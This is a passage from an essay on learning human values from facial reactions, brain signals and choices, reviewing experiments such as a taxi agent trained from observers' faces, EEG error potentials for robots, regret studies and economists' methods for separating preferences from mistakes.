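Players' own reports of their feelings are the nearest substitute. *Knowledge-based Emotion Recognition using Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier research in which observers who knew the situation agreed better with such reports than observers who saw only a face. This supports giving observers the context. It is weaker evidence that the observers' theory is true, because a person who reports how she felt about losing may rely on the same ideas about how losers feel.

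A better defence of agreement is that daily life corrects people who misread others. If a man keeps buying his sister scarves because he thinks she smiles at them, and she keeps giving them away, he will eventually notice. Rules for reading emotions that survive a lifetime of such correction must at least fit what people do next. But this only tests whether people's expressions match their choices. They would also match if the sister wanted the scarves, frowned when she received them and gave them away by mistake.

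Agreement about what an emotion means matters more on Armstrong's view, in which normative assumptions help define a person's values. If nearly everyone reads a smile the same way, that is some evidence about which definition they would accept. They might still reject that definition after seeing its implications, as the observers of *Golden Balls* might if they learned how often they had been wrong.

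Observers also agree least about how individuals differ from the typical person, which is where an inference about values would be most useful. Houlihan and colleagues asked people how particular players would differ from a typical one. People disagreed about many of the players, and the model's concordance for these differences was only 0.44. Where people did agree, they had little evidence. For example, they thought a software engineer would mind being cheated more than a city councillor would, though they knew only each man's photograph, job and choice in the game.

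## Agents trained on facial reactions

An experimenter can know what people want by paying them for particular outcomes, which someone watching *Golden Balls* can't do. If a student earns six dollars whenever a toy taxi picks up a passenger, she presumably wants it to pick up passengers, and a camera can record her facial reaction when it does.

Researchers have used people's emotional reactions to train machines. Someone who watches a robot vacuum cleaner get stuck under the sofa may scowl without meaning to teach it anything, but a machine that could interpret the scowl could learn from it. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes doing this in two stages. First, people watch an agent perform a task with known rewards, and a model learns to predict the rewards from their faces. Then an agent attempts a task without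 being given the rewards, and the model estimates them from an observer's face.

### A taxi and a pile of poker chips

In the training task, a taxi moves around an eight-by-eight grid. It earns 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and loses 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people watched three episodes each. Their average age was 20, and most were computer science students. They started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each episode. Each point was worth a dollar, and the researchers added or removed chips after every episode. At the end, participants exchanged their chips for a gift card. They also chose how their vehicle looked, which the researchers hoped would make them care more about the result.

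The researchers designed the taxi to drive badly. After each pick-up or crash, it chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and it sometimes changed course on the way. The participants knew that the researchers were recording their reactions, but nobody told them that an agent would learn from those reactions.

Before training a model, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched the participants' faces beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. They averaged 0.21 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. This means they put about 60% of pairs in the right order. The best of the six scored 0.57, or about 78% of pairs, and was the only one who did clearly better than chance.

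The model takes measurements of facial and head movements over a short period and outputs a probability for each of the three rewards. Its input doesn't include the taxi or the map, so the researchers can use it with a different task.

The agent combines these probabilities using Bayes' rule. There are six ways to assign three rewards to three kinds of object. Suppose the taxi drives into a blue object, and the model estimates from the observer's face a 50% probability that the reward was +6, 30% that it was −1 and 20% that it was −5. The agent multiplies the probability of each assignment by the model's probability for the reward that assignment gives to blue objects. If all six assignments were equally likely at first, there is now a 50% chance that blue objects are the passengers. A second identical reaction raises this to 66%.

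### What the faces revealed

Cui and colleagues held out one episode from each participant for testing. On these episodes, the model ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024) when it had also learned from the researchers' notes on gestures such as frowns and nods. Without the notes, the evidence that it did better than chance was weaker (p = 0.02).

The researchers then tested whether an agent could learn from a live observer. Because of the pandemic, they recruited ten friends, who watched at home without pay or a practice drive. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than it would have by driving at random. In seven, the agent ended up favouring rewards that lead to the best driving, but it became confident of them in only three.

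In the second task, fourteen of the original participants watched a robot arm sort objects. They earned $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else it put there. A model trained only on reactions to the taxi scored how positive their faces looked. The researchers averaged these scores over participants and used them to rank eight arm movements. This ranking correlated with the true one (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034), which is good evidence that the model had learned something more general than how people react to taxis. But each average included about twelve faces, and the model had already trained on reactions from all of these people, so the result doesn't show that a robot could learn a new task from one stranger.

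The recordings can also be used to test the rule that people applied to Grace, that someone who looks pleased has got what she wanted. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise, but smiles in the recordings were common and had little connection with whether something good or bad had just happened to the taxi. Frowns tended to go with bad events and nods with good ones, so a model trained on known rewards can learn which expressions are reliable.

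Facial reactions were less informative about how good or bad an event was. People reacted similarly to losing $1 and losing $5. When the researchers started the agent with a mistaken belief about the rewards, the hardest to correct was 90% confidence in the ranking that swapped roadblocks and parked cars.

The researchers also tried to predict the regret of each of the taxi's moves, meaning how much worse it was than the best move available. The model did no better than always guessing the average. The researchers suspect that the measurements were at fault, because a face looks much the same from one moment to the next while the quality of the moves changes. The model could detect from a face that something bad had happened to the taxi, but not that the taxi had made a bad decision.

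### Key presses instead of payments

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) got their labels from the participants. They used TAMER, a method in which a person presses one key to approve of an agent's actions and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict this feedback and chooses the actions it predicts the person will approve of.

At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained an agent to play a version of *Super Mario Bros*, and 498 of them provided usable data. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the agent, though only their key presses did. Some also competed with family or friends in the same room, with everyone's score on a leaderboard.

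A neural network then learned to predict about 207,000 key presses from two-second clips of the trainers' faces. For people it had not trained on, it was right 66% of the time when they had neither competed nor been told that their faces mattered, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 70% when people were told that their faces mattered, 73% when they competed, and 78% when both applied. Li and colleagues found that people exaggerated their expressions when they thought the agent was learning from them, which made the key presses easier to predict.

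The researchers trained agents by replaying recorded sessions, replacing the real key presses with ones predicted from people's faces, so no agent learned from someone's reactions live. In the three conditions where the predictions were less accurate, agents did only a little better than with random feedback. In the fourth, they reached a score of around 10, compared with the roughly 20 they would have reached with perfect predictions.

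Key presses can reflect goals that a payment would not. Some trainers eventually tried to teach Mario to pick up mushrooms, which earned no points under the researchers' scoring system, and the agents' scores fell. If the researchers had labelled faces by the score, they would have treated these trainers' pleasure at a mushroom as a reaction to an event of no value.

But a key press is also an action, so the network could not distinguish an ordinary trainer from one who always pressed the wrong key and smiled at what she disliked. Such a trainer is very unlikely because the researchers had told everyone what the keys meant, and those instructions are the main reason to trust the labels.

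### Why known rewards remove the reversal

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, study the same problem for behaviour. They wanted an algorithm to learn from examples how a person plans, so that nobody would have to list the person's biases in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues looked for assumptions that would make it possible.

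They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This rules out a planner that changes arbitrarily from one task to the next, but not the reversed pair, because a person can be self-defeating in the same way in every environment. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the algorithm knows the person's reward function on some of the tasks.

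They tested both on simulated demonstrators who move around a grid of good and bad squares. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones, and some were overconfident that their moves would work as intended. The algorithm represents the planner as a neural network. With known rewards, it trains the network on 7,000 demonstrations, then keeps the network fixed and infers which rewards would explain another 1,000. Without known rewards, it first trains the network to imitate optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the demonstrations.

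To measure success, the researchers planned a route using the inferred rewards and calculated how much of the largest possible true reward it would collect. The averages over twelve demonstrators were:

| What the algorithm relies on | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Known rewards on some tasks | 89.5% |
| A planner that starts near optimal and then adjusts | 86.4% |
| A fixed assumption of noisy rationality | 79.7% |
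| A fixed assumption of perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% |

The algorithm in the last row also predicted behaviour best. In new grids, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, while the one with known rewards predicted 62%. An observer who picked the algorithm that best predicts behaviour would therefore pick the one that had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

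Shah and colleagues are cautious about their successful methods. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98% of the possible reward, compared with 87% for the network that learned from known rewards, so learning the planner reduced the reward recovered. But when the demonstrator's choices were noisy, the exact algorithm recovered only about 9%, because its built-in planner didn't match the demonstrator's. The experiments were simulations, where the researchers could set the true rewards.

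Known rewards help with faces for the same reason. If we know R on a training task, we can reject the reversed triple (−p, −e, −R) there because it contains the wrong reward. Comparing the faces with the known rewards then shows which expressions go with high reward and which with low. If we also assume that e stays the same on new tasks, we can use it to interpret faces where R is unknown. Without that assumption, the same expression could signal high reward for taxis and low reward for everything else.

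The participants in the taxi experiment only watched, so their own planning had no effect on what happened. The researchers could therefore fit a reaction model without knowing how well the participants make decisions, which they couldn't have done if the participants had been driving.

### What the payment assumes

The researchers know how much they paid, but they have to assume the participants wanted the money. If a student secretly hoped to lose his chips, his labels would all be wrong, and the researchers could not tell from his face. Calibration therefore still requires a normative assumption, but instead of assuming what faces mean, the researchers assume that students prefer a larger gift card to a smaller one, which is much easier to defend.

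It is less clear whether participants were reacting to the payment. Everyone earned money when the taxi collected passengers and lost money when it crashed. But people may wince at a crash even if they lose no money, so the model may have partly learned how faces respond to crashes. The sorting task makes this less of a worry, though people may also have views about what belongs in a recycling bin. A better test would be to pay some participants for crashes and check whether they wince when the taxi avoids a parked car, as they would if they were reacting to the money.

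In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used cameras worn around the neck to record people's faces as they watched 30 short videos. Ten showed a person making a mistake, ten showed a robot making one, and ten showed nothing going wrong. A model learned to tell from the face whether the viewer was reacting to a failure, and it outperformed models that used ordinary video. The known label was the type of video, and the viewers had no money at stake. If a viewer laughed with delight when a robot fell over playing football, the model would be right to detect a failure, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the viewer wanted the robot to stay upright.

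### Faces in ordinary conversation

Psychologists disagree about whether a single rule links faces to emotions. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) describe three main positions. According to basic emotion theories, everyone is born with a set of emotions that have distinctive expressions. Constructionists think people learn emotions as concepts, built from simpler feelings such as pleasantness and arousal. Appraisal theorists think emotions depend on how people evaluate events, as in the model of *Golden Balls*. Cui and colleagues mention another view, that people use facial expressions to influence one another.

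These theories have different implications for calibration. If the basic emotion theory is right, a model trained on students in Texas could work for almost anyone. If people learn their emotions, the model may need retraining for people with a different upbringing. If expressions are social tools, the model may fail even for a student it was trained on when somebody else enters the room.

Results from these systems give some support to more than one theory. The museum visitors were easier to read when they thought their faces would communicate something, as the social view predicts. But the network also did better than chance on visitors who hadn't been told this, and the students watching the taxi weren't trying to communicate with it.

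In a harder test by Janssens and colleagues, forty people each had six conversations with a robot about cooking. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made an irrelevant comment. After each exchange, the participants pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake, and they reported mistakes in 27% of about 2,600 exchanges. Models that predicted these reports from the participants' faces barely did better than chance.

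The researchers then checked whether the models were at fault. The same approach recognised confusion in short online clips of people with very expressive faces. Human raters who watched the conversations also found only about half of the mistakes. The researchers conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The button may have contributed, because someone who can report a mistake by pressing it has less need to frown.

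A missing facial reaction causes a different failure from a reversed reaction model. If a man's face shows nothing when the robot interrupts him, knowing the direction of e doesn't help, because there is no reaction to interpret. An agent that treated his calm face as approval would keep interrupting. High accuracy figures can hide this problem. Some expression-recognition systems are right up to 97% of the time, but Janssens and colleagues point out that researchers train and test them on extreme examples of each emotion, which seldom occur in everyday life.

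Calibrating on each person separately could solve part of this. Parreira and colleagues' model worked especially well on new data from people it had already trained on, and *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses a separate decoder for each of its twelve participants. But then each new user has to provide examples for which somebody knows the reward, so the machine can no longer learn from reactions alone.

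Some recent work looks for other involuntary signals. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded where 59 people looked and moved their mouse while reading answers from language models. The participants also said which answers they preferred, and the researchers used these statements as labels. A model that used only the text predicted the preferences correctly 55% of the time, and adding the eye and mouse data raised this to 64%. This gain is useful for companies whose users rarely rate answers. Training eight language models with the predictions that included eye and mouse data improved their answers nearly three times as much as training with predictions from text alone.

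Eye and mouse movements mainly show what people pay attention to, which is even less directly connected to value than a frown. A reader may stay on a paragraph because it is useful or because it makes no sense. Chang and colleagues also found that some people read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some hardly read the answer at all.

### When the agent improves

A model calibrated on reactions to one agent may also be inaccurate for reactions to a better one. In the earlier formula r = v − m, v is the value of an event and m is what the person expected. If the badly driven taxi hits all three kinds of object equally often, the average event has a value of (6 − 1 − 5)/3 = 0. If the person expects that average, m is 0 and the reaction equals the reward, which is ideal for calibration.

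Now suppose that the taxi learns to drive well, so that 90% of its events are passengers, 5% are roadblocks and 5% are parked cars. An observer who gets used to this expects

m = 0.9 × 6 − 0.05 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 5.1.

A passenger now produces a reaction of only 0.9. On the old scale, this is closer to the −1 of a roadblock than to the +6 of a passenger, so the model would classify the pickup as hitting a roadblock. An agent that relied on the model might then stop picking up passengers because its own improvement had weakened the reactions to them.

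The formula is a simplification, and people may stay pleased about money for longer than it implies. But MacGlashan and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues describe, make a similar assumption about deliberate feedback. In their method, a trainer praises a correct action at first, then gives less praise as the agent learns to choose it reliably. The agent doesn't treat the fading praise as disapproval because the method measures feedback relative to the agent's current behaviour. A facial reaction model could use the same correction if it had information about the observer's current expectations. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't account for changing expectations.

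Observers' expectations also depend on how they think the agent learns, which they often misunderstand. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, examined 816 statements by people who had watched a simulated cleaning robot learn. Many took its exploration for random movement or concluded that it wasn't learning. Such an observer may frown while the robot tries a route that will soon prove useful. Her frown would accurately reflect her disappointment, but the robot would be wrong to infer that she disliked the route.

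### Values that nobody can pay for

The largest single event in the taxi task was worth $6. No experimenter can set the value that a man places on seeing his mother, so any model of how he reacts to not seeing her has to be built from situations with less at stake. The model might still correctly predict whether his reaction is positive or negative. If he frowns at losing five dollars and at losing a football match, it is reasonable to guess that he won't smile at losing something he loves.

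There are also reasons for doubt. In the taxi task, reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, and the model learned from short stretches of video. The man may grimace as soon as the train leaves, but he may not regret missing the visit until his mother falls ill the following winter. By then he could be reacting to many other things. People also have more reason to control their expressions when a lot is at stake. Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a machine is learning from their reactions could deliberately change those reactions.

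Researchers could test part of this without paying anyone by using football supporters, who care about results far more than most students care about a few dollars. A model trained on reactions to poker chips should be able to infer from a supporter's face which side has just scored. If it failed, there would be little reason to trust it about the man and his mother. Passing would be evidence that it works at higher stakes, but researchers could check its answers only because it is usually obvious which team a supporter wants to win.

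## Regret and error signals measured in the brain

People can hide a grimace, but they have less control over the brain activity that comes before it. If a scanner or a cap of electrodes picks up a reaction before someone has decided what to say or how to look, politeness and pretence have had less chance to distort it. Such a signal may still need interpretation. Alice's poker hand is a good test of whether it does, because Armstrong and Mindermann describe what an observer might find inside her head.

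### Two algorithms for one call

In the example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls either because she wants the money and trusts her full house, or because she wants Bob to win and trusts his confident manner. These explanations correspond to different programs, but both produce a call in this hand.

The two programs would act differently in other poker hands. If Alice had weak cards and Bob looked confident, the first program would fold and the second would call. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in practice we would find out what she wants by watching her in other situations, such as one where she knows what Bob is holding. But they add that we already rely on many normative assumptions when we judge other people's behaviour.

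In a harder case, two versions of Alice behave the same way in every hand because they run the same program. Her brain computes a number x from the cards, and she calls whenever x is above one half. The versions differ only in what x means. If x is her estimate of her own chance of winning, she wants the money. If x is her estimate of Bob's chance, she wants Bob to win, but she is so bad at poker that she thinks her full house favours him.

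Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to the problem of symbol grounding, which asks how a symbol inside a system comes to stand for something outside it. If an observer saw x rise whenever Alice got good cards, they would naturally take x for her own chance of winning. That assumes she knows which cards are good, since x would rise with the same cards if she confused good cards with bad ones. This is much weaker than assuming she chooses well in general, but it is still an assumption about her competence.

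### A short rule for a complicated reward

Armstrong has also argued that a rule for reading an agent's internals can be far simpler than the reward function it finds. He imagines a rule that searches an agent's program for two components, one that turns a history of events into a number and another that uses the first to choose actions. If the rule can confirm that the agent always acts by running the second component on the first, it returns the first as the reward function. Otherwise it returns a reward of zero. This rule takes only a few lines to write, even though the reward function it returns could be enormously long.

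This helps with the worry that a sensible account of human values has to contain a huge amount of detail. An observer with access to the program doesn't have to write the detail down, because a short rule can specify where it is. Armstrong acknowledges that no procedure can check every possible program for these components, and that a human brain would get a reward of zero under this rule. He hopes for a more elaborate rule that works on humans, and he sees no reason why it must be as complicated as human values.

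The rule as he states it also ignores whether an agent is trying to raise or lower a quantity. A car's route planner calculates how long each route would take and picks the quickest. Travel time is a number, and the program chooses by running a search on it, so the rule would return travel time as the reward. This would imply that the route planner values long journeys and always fails to choose them. We could add that an agent values whatever it tends to increase. This gives the right answer for the route planner, but it is a normative assumption and serves the same purpose as assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want.

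### Regret over the other wheel

Neuroscientists can study regret by controlling what a person learns about a rejected option. In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, Camille, Coricelli and colleagues (2004) asked people to choose between two wheels of fortune on a screen. Each wheel had two sectors, each worth a win or loss of 50 or 200 francs, and the size of a sector showed its probability. Participants saw only the result of their chosen wheel in some blocks of trials, and the results of both wheels in others. They then rated how they felt, from −50 (extremely sad) to +50 (extremely happy), while the researchers measured how well their skin conducted electricity, a sign of emotional arousal.

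The result on the rejected wheel strongly affected how the 18 healthy participants felt about their own result. Losing 50 felt very bad if the other wheel had won 200, but hardly mattered if the other wheel had lost 200. Even winning 50 made people unhappy if the other wheel had won more. Missing a win of 200 also felt worse when it was on the rejected wheel than when it was on another sector of the chosen one. The researchers call the feeling about the rejected wheel regret and the feeling about the other sector disappointment, because only regret comes from having made the wrong choice.

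Five patients had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes that is active when people evaluate rewards. They were happier when they won than when they lost, but the result of the rejected wheel had no effect on how they rated their feelings and no visible effect on their skin responses. The experimenter checked before each rating that they had noticed this result. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes responded much as healthy people did.

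Camille and colleagues identified regret as the extra unhappiness participants reported when the other wheel did better. They did not ask participants whether they felt regret. Interpreting the effects of the brain damage therefore depends partly on self-reports, the kind of evidence that brain signals were supposed to improve on.

The patients also chose differently. Healthy participants were influenced by the expected value of each wheel and by how much regret it might cause, whereas the patients followed expected value alone, as standard decision theory recommends given the odds on the screen. On average, the healthy participants won 367 francs and the patients lost 110. The patients lost money because the researchers had arranged for the wheel with the higher expected value to win less often, so that participants would have enough bad outcomes to react to. The difference in winnings is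 therefore weak evidence that regret improves decisions.

We can describe the healthy participants in two ways. If they value avoiding regret, it is rational for them to give up some expected money to avoid it, and regret belongs in the reward function. If they value only money, their fear of regret is a bias and belongs in the planner. The lesions are evidence that a particular part of the brain helps regret influence choices, which fits both descriptions.

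The patients, who clearly preferred winning to losing, are also a reminder that an absence of regret doesn't show indifference.

### Regret in the scanner

Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues (2005) used similar wheels in *Regret and its avoidance* while measuring brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects changes in blood oxygen. A computer chose the wheel in half of the trials, so participants had no reason to feel responsible. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards, differed clearly between wins and losses only when participants had chosen for themselves.

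To measure regret, the researchers subtracted the result of the chosen wheel from the result of the rejected one. Someone who lost 200 when the other wheel won 200 had a regret of 400, the highest level in the experiment. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the hippocampus rose with this number. During the experiment, participants increasingly avoided choices they might regret. As they did so, activity increased in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, and this pattern returned just before they chose.

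Participants had rated their feelings only in a practice session before the scan. During the scan, the researchers inferred regret from the payoffs. This measure depends on where the arrows happened to stop rather than on the odds, so it isn't regret in the technical sense either. Like the taxi experiment, it assumes that participants want money. *Understanding Others' Regret* (2009) also measures regret by the difference between the two gambles, along with the player's responsibility for the choice.

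### Later evidence about regret and the brain

Later studies have linked regret to several other brain regions. *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression*, a review, describes one study that found lower activity in the ventral striatum when the rejected option would have been better. Another found that the amygdala responded more strongly to such outcomes when people were more responsible for them. *Cerebellar damage impairs the self-rating of regret feeling in a gambling task* (2015) reports that damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, also impairs people's ratings of their own regret.

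Changing a brain region's activity gives better evidence of cause than observing it in a scanner. In *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making* (2021), researchers passed a weak current through the scalp to the left orbitofrontal cortex and found that it altered regret. They acknowledge, however, that even when participants lost, their result was better than the one they had missed, which Coricelli and colleagues would have called relief rather than regret.

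*Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases* (2021) found only four studies of how brain lesions affect thoughts about what might have been. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018) describes patients with prefrontal damage who had fewer such thoughts spontaneously but did as well as healthy people when asked specific questions. Perhaps some patients don't feel regret because they don't think to compare what happened with what might have happened, even though they would care about the answer.

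Inferring regret from activity in one brain region is risky, because many regions are involved and each does other things as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a region is active 80% of the time when a person feels regret and 30% of the time when she doesn't, and that she feels regret on a fifth of all occasions. The probability that she feels regret when the region is active is then 0.16/(0.16 + 0.24), or 40%.

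Some researchers have identified regret without any report of a feeling. *The Road Not Taken* describes recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats. After a rat made an error, its brain activity briefly represented the place where it could have got a reward. The researchers interpret this as the rat experiencing regret, because regret requires a comparison with a better alternative. The recordings are good evidence that the rat represented the alternative, but they don't show whether it felt bad about missing it. The researchers rely on a theory of what regret is to answer that question.

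### Brain responses to a mistake

A scanner is too large and expensive for everyday use, so researchers who want machines to learn from brain signals usually use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. They look for error-related potentials, characteristic voltage changes that occur when a person notices a mistake, including one made by a machine. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) presents these signals as an alternative to writing a reward function by hand, which can require expert knowledge of the task. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the signals are involuntary, so people can give feedback without interrupting what they are doing.

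To detect these potentials, researchers record many moments labelled "error" or "no error", then train a decoder to tell them apart. Even a very accurate decoder may simply reproduce the rule the researchers used to label the moments.

*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that learned which action a person wanted in response to each hand gesture. A decoder used the person's brain signals to detect errors, meaning actions that didn't match the gesture. With seven people and a simulated robot, the decoder's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on errors and on correct actions) was 91%. The robot used the decoder's output as its reward, and this was enough for it to learn to recognise the gestures and match them to actions.

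How close a robot arm should pass to a wine glass has no correct answer, unlike which gesture means what. In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021) wanted a robot to learn each user's preference. Thirteen people started the arm's movements with a joystick and released it if they expected a collision. The researchers labelled each release as an error and trained a decoder on the half-second of EEG that followed.

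On new movements, the decoder was correct 83% of the time when it examined the right moment and 70% of the time when it had to monitor the whole movement. About one movement in six was an error, so a decoder that never detected an error would be correct about 84% of the time by a simple count. To know how useful the decoder is, we also need to know what share of the errors it caught.

The system weighted each of the robot's movements by 1 minus the decoder's estimated probability of an error. It then used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that favoured the movements with high weights, so the robot didn't have to rely on single detections. The system needed fewer than five demonstrations to learn how each person wanted the robot to avoid the glass. People whose decoders were less accurate released the joystick more often, which the researchers attribute to wrongly weighted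 movements.

Batzianoulis and colleagues also considered whether the decoder was detecting the hand movement rather than the judgement behind it. They found an increase in a slow brain rhythm associated with noticing errors, and ran a control experiment in which participants watched while someone else held the joystick. But even if a decoder ignores the hand movement, researchers still need the joystick to interpret its output, just as key presses were needed to interpret the museum visitors' faces.

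### Recorded brains and simulated robots

Kim's more recent master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), tests whether such signals can help with harder tasks. Kim trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past several obstacles. The brain signals came from older recordings of twelve people watching a real robot. For each person, Kim trained a decoder on the other eleven people's recordings to detect whether the robot had made an error in a trial. Most decoders were between 70% and 90% accurate.

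In the last third of training, the robot arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions almost never succeeded, while one with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded in 54%. This is good evidence that a robot can learn from a noisy signal.

Kim also concludes that the arm learned people's unspoken preferences, such as keeping a safe distance from obstacles. This doesn't follow, because none of the twelve people ever saw the simulated arm. For a recording to carry information about one of the arm's movements, somebody would have had to pair them using a rule for which movements count as errors. The arm would then have learned the preferences from that rule, which the researcher already had.

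*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* uses the same recordings to study how much weight the arm should give the brain signal. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without the signal, 37% with a weight of 0.3 and 14% with a weight of 0.5. These figures are rough, because the standard deviations were around 40 percentage points. In Kim's thesis, the best results came at a weight of 0.7, the highest tested. Even with a good decoder, somebody has to decide how much weight the brain signal should get when it conflicts with the task's reward.

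Researchers have also used error potentials to correct a machine's reading of other brain signals. In *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* (2025), a person plays a version of the game Snake by imagining movements, and an agent learns what each imagined movement means, using the person's error potentials as its reward. The researchers tested this on recorded data. All thirteen studies in the review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (2026) took place in laboratories.

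### What an error potential could tell us about Alice

Batzianoulis and colleagues describe error potentials as responses to actions that don't match a person's expectations. In most experiments the errors are both unexpected and unwanted, so the recordings can't show which of the two the brain is responding to. The difference matters for Alice. Suppose that she calls and wins the hand. There are at least three accounts of her:

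| What Alice wants | How she judges the hand | Winning is |
|---|---|---|
| The money | From the cards, so she expects to win | Expected and wanted |
| Bob to win | From Bob's manner, so she expects to lose | Unexpected and unwanted |
| Bob to win | From the cards, so she expects to win but calls by mistake | Expected and unwanted |

If her brain shows no error response, we have evidence against the Alice who judged the hand from Bob's manner, whether such responses are to unexpected or unwanted outcomes. A brain signal can therefore distinguish between people who did the same thing. But the Alice who called by mistake also expected to win, so we can rule her out only if the responses are to unwanted outcomes.

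Internal data can distinguish agents whose behaviour is identical, as Alice's case shows on a small scale. It doesn't follow that such data can reveal values without a normative assumption, though many people who hope to read values from the brain seem to conflate the two claims. A brain response fits into the earlier algebra in the same place as a grimace, so the reversed account remains possible here too. More detailed recordings can rule out many possible rules connecting reward to brain activity, but somebody still has to say which responses indicate something good for the person.

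Researchers could try to tell from the brain itself whether a response is positive or negative, by counting it as positive if it makes a person more likely to repeat what led to it. They could measure this without asking anyone how they feel, and it would probably give the right answer for a robot arm and a wine glass. It would give a worse answer for a smoker who wants to quit. Nicotine makes her more likely to light another cigarette, so under this rule her craving would count as one of her values and her attempts to stop would count as mistakes.

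## Economists who compare happiness reports with choices

Many economists would reach the same conclusion about the smoker by different reasoning. They traditionally use revealed preference, which assumes that people choose what is best for them. On this assumption, a woman who lights a cigarette must value smoking it more than leaving it in the packet. Economists using this method take the planner to be rational and infer the reward function from behaviour. To call the cigarette a mistake, they have to assume a different planner.

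Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe a three-step method for separating a person's preferences from her mistakes. The economist first assumes just enough about the person's preferences to infer her beliefs from her bets, then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, the economist looks for a theory of her mistakes that also explains her behaviour elsewhere, and uses it to work out what she wants.

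### A bet that reveals a mistake

They illustrate the method with numbers in a companion paper. A fair coin has just come up heads three times, and a woman can choose between two bets on the next flip:

| Bet | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | $85 | $120 |
| B | $120 | $90 |

She chooses A, although B is better for anyone who wants money. Both bets pay $120 half the time, but B pays $90 the other half and A pays $85. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, accepting a lower payment on tails to have the $120 on heads. When she has seen no flips, she always takes the better bet.

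Let q be the probability that she gives to tails, and u(x) the value she places on x dollars. If she picks the bet she expects to be worth more, choosing A means that

(1 − q)u(85) + q·u(120) > (1 − q)u(120) + q·u(90),

which rearranges to

q[u(120) − u(90)] > (1 − q)[u(120) − u(85)].

If she prefers more money to less, the bracket on the right is larger, so q must be greater than one half. She thinks tails is due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

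She then bets on fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She gives up a piece of fruit, however the coin lands, to get oranges on tails. Suppose, with invented figures, that she thinks tails has a 70% chance and values an apple at 1 and an orange at 2. The four-fruit bet is then worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8 to her, and the five-fruit bet is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, conclude that she likes oranges more than apples, even though her bets serve that preference badly.

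The fruit bets alone would not support this conclusion, because a woman who preferred apples and expected another head would make the same choice. The money bets rule out that explanation, but only if we make assumptions about error. To treat the choice of A as evidence of a false belief, we have to assume that the woman wants more money, that a dollar is worth the same to her after heads as after tails, and that she picks whichever bet she thinks is better. We also have to assume that she makes the same mistake about the coin when fruit is at stake.

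The reversed account still fits all her choices, including the sensible ones before any flips. In that account, she wants to lose money, prefers apples to oranges, believes that tails is due, and always picks the bet she thinks is worse. Kőszegi and Rabin do not discuss her, but they do consider a woman who simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. They call such preferences "wacky" and favor the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it is simpler and applies to other situations. They acknowledge that choices can't establish their assumptions, but reply that ordinary economics relies on the same kind of assumptions.

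The method is more useful when applied to investors. Small investors often lose much of their return to transaction costs because they trade frequently. They may trade because they enjoy it or because they think they can beat the market. If they also bet that the shares they just bought will outperform others, the second explanation becomes much more likely.

People can also bet on their own behaviour. Suppose a man can attach a penny to one of two snacks and will receive the penny only if he later chooses that snack. He attaches it to the apple but then chooses the candy. If he prefers a penny to nothing, and a penny is too little to affect his choice of snack, he mispredicted what he would do.

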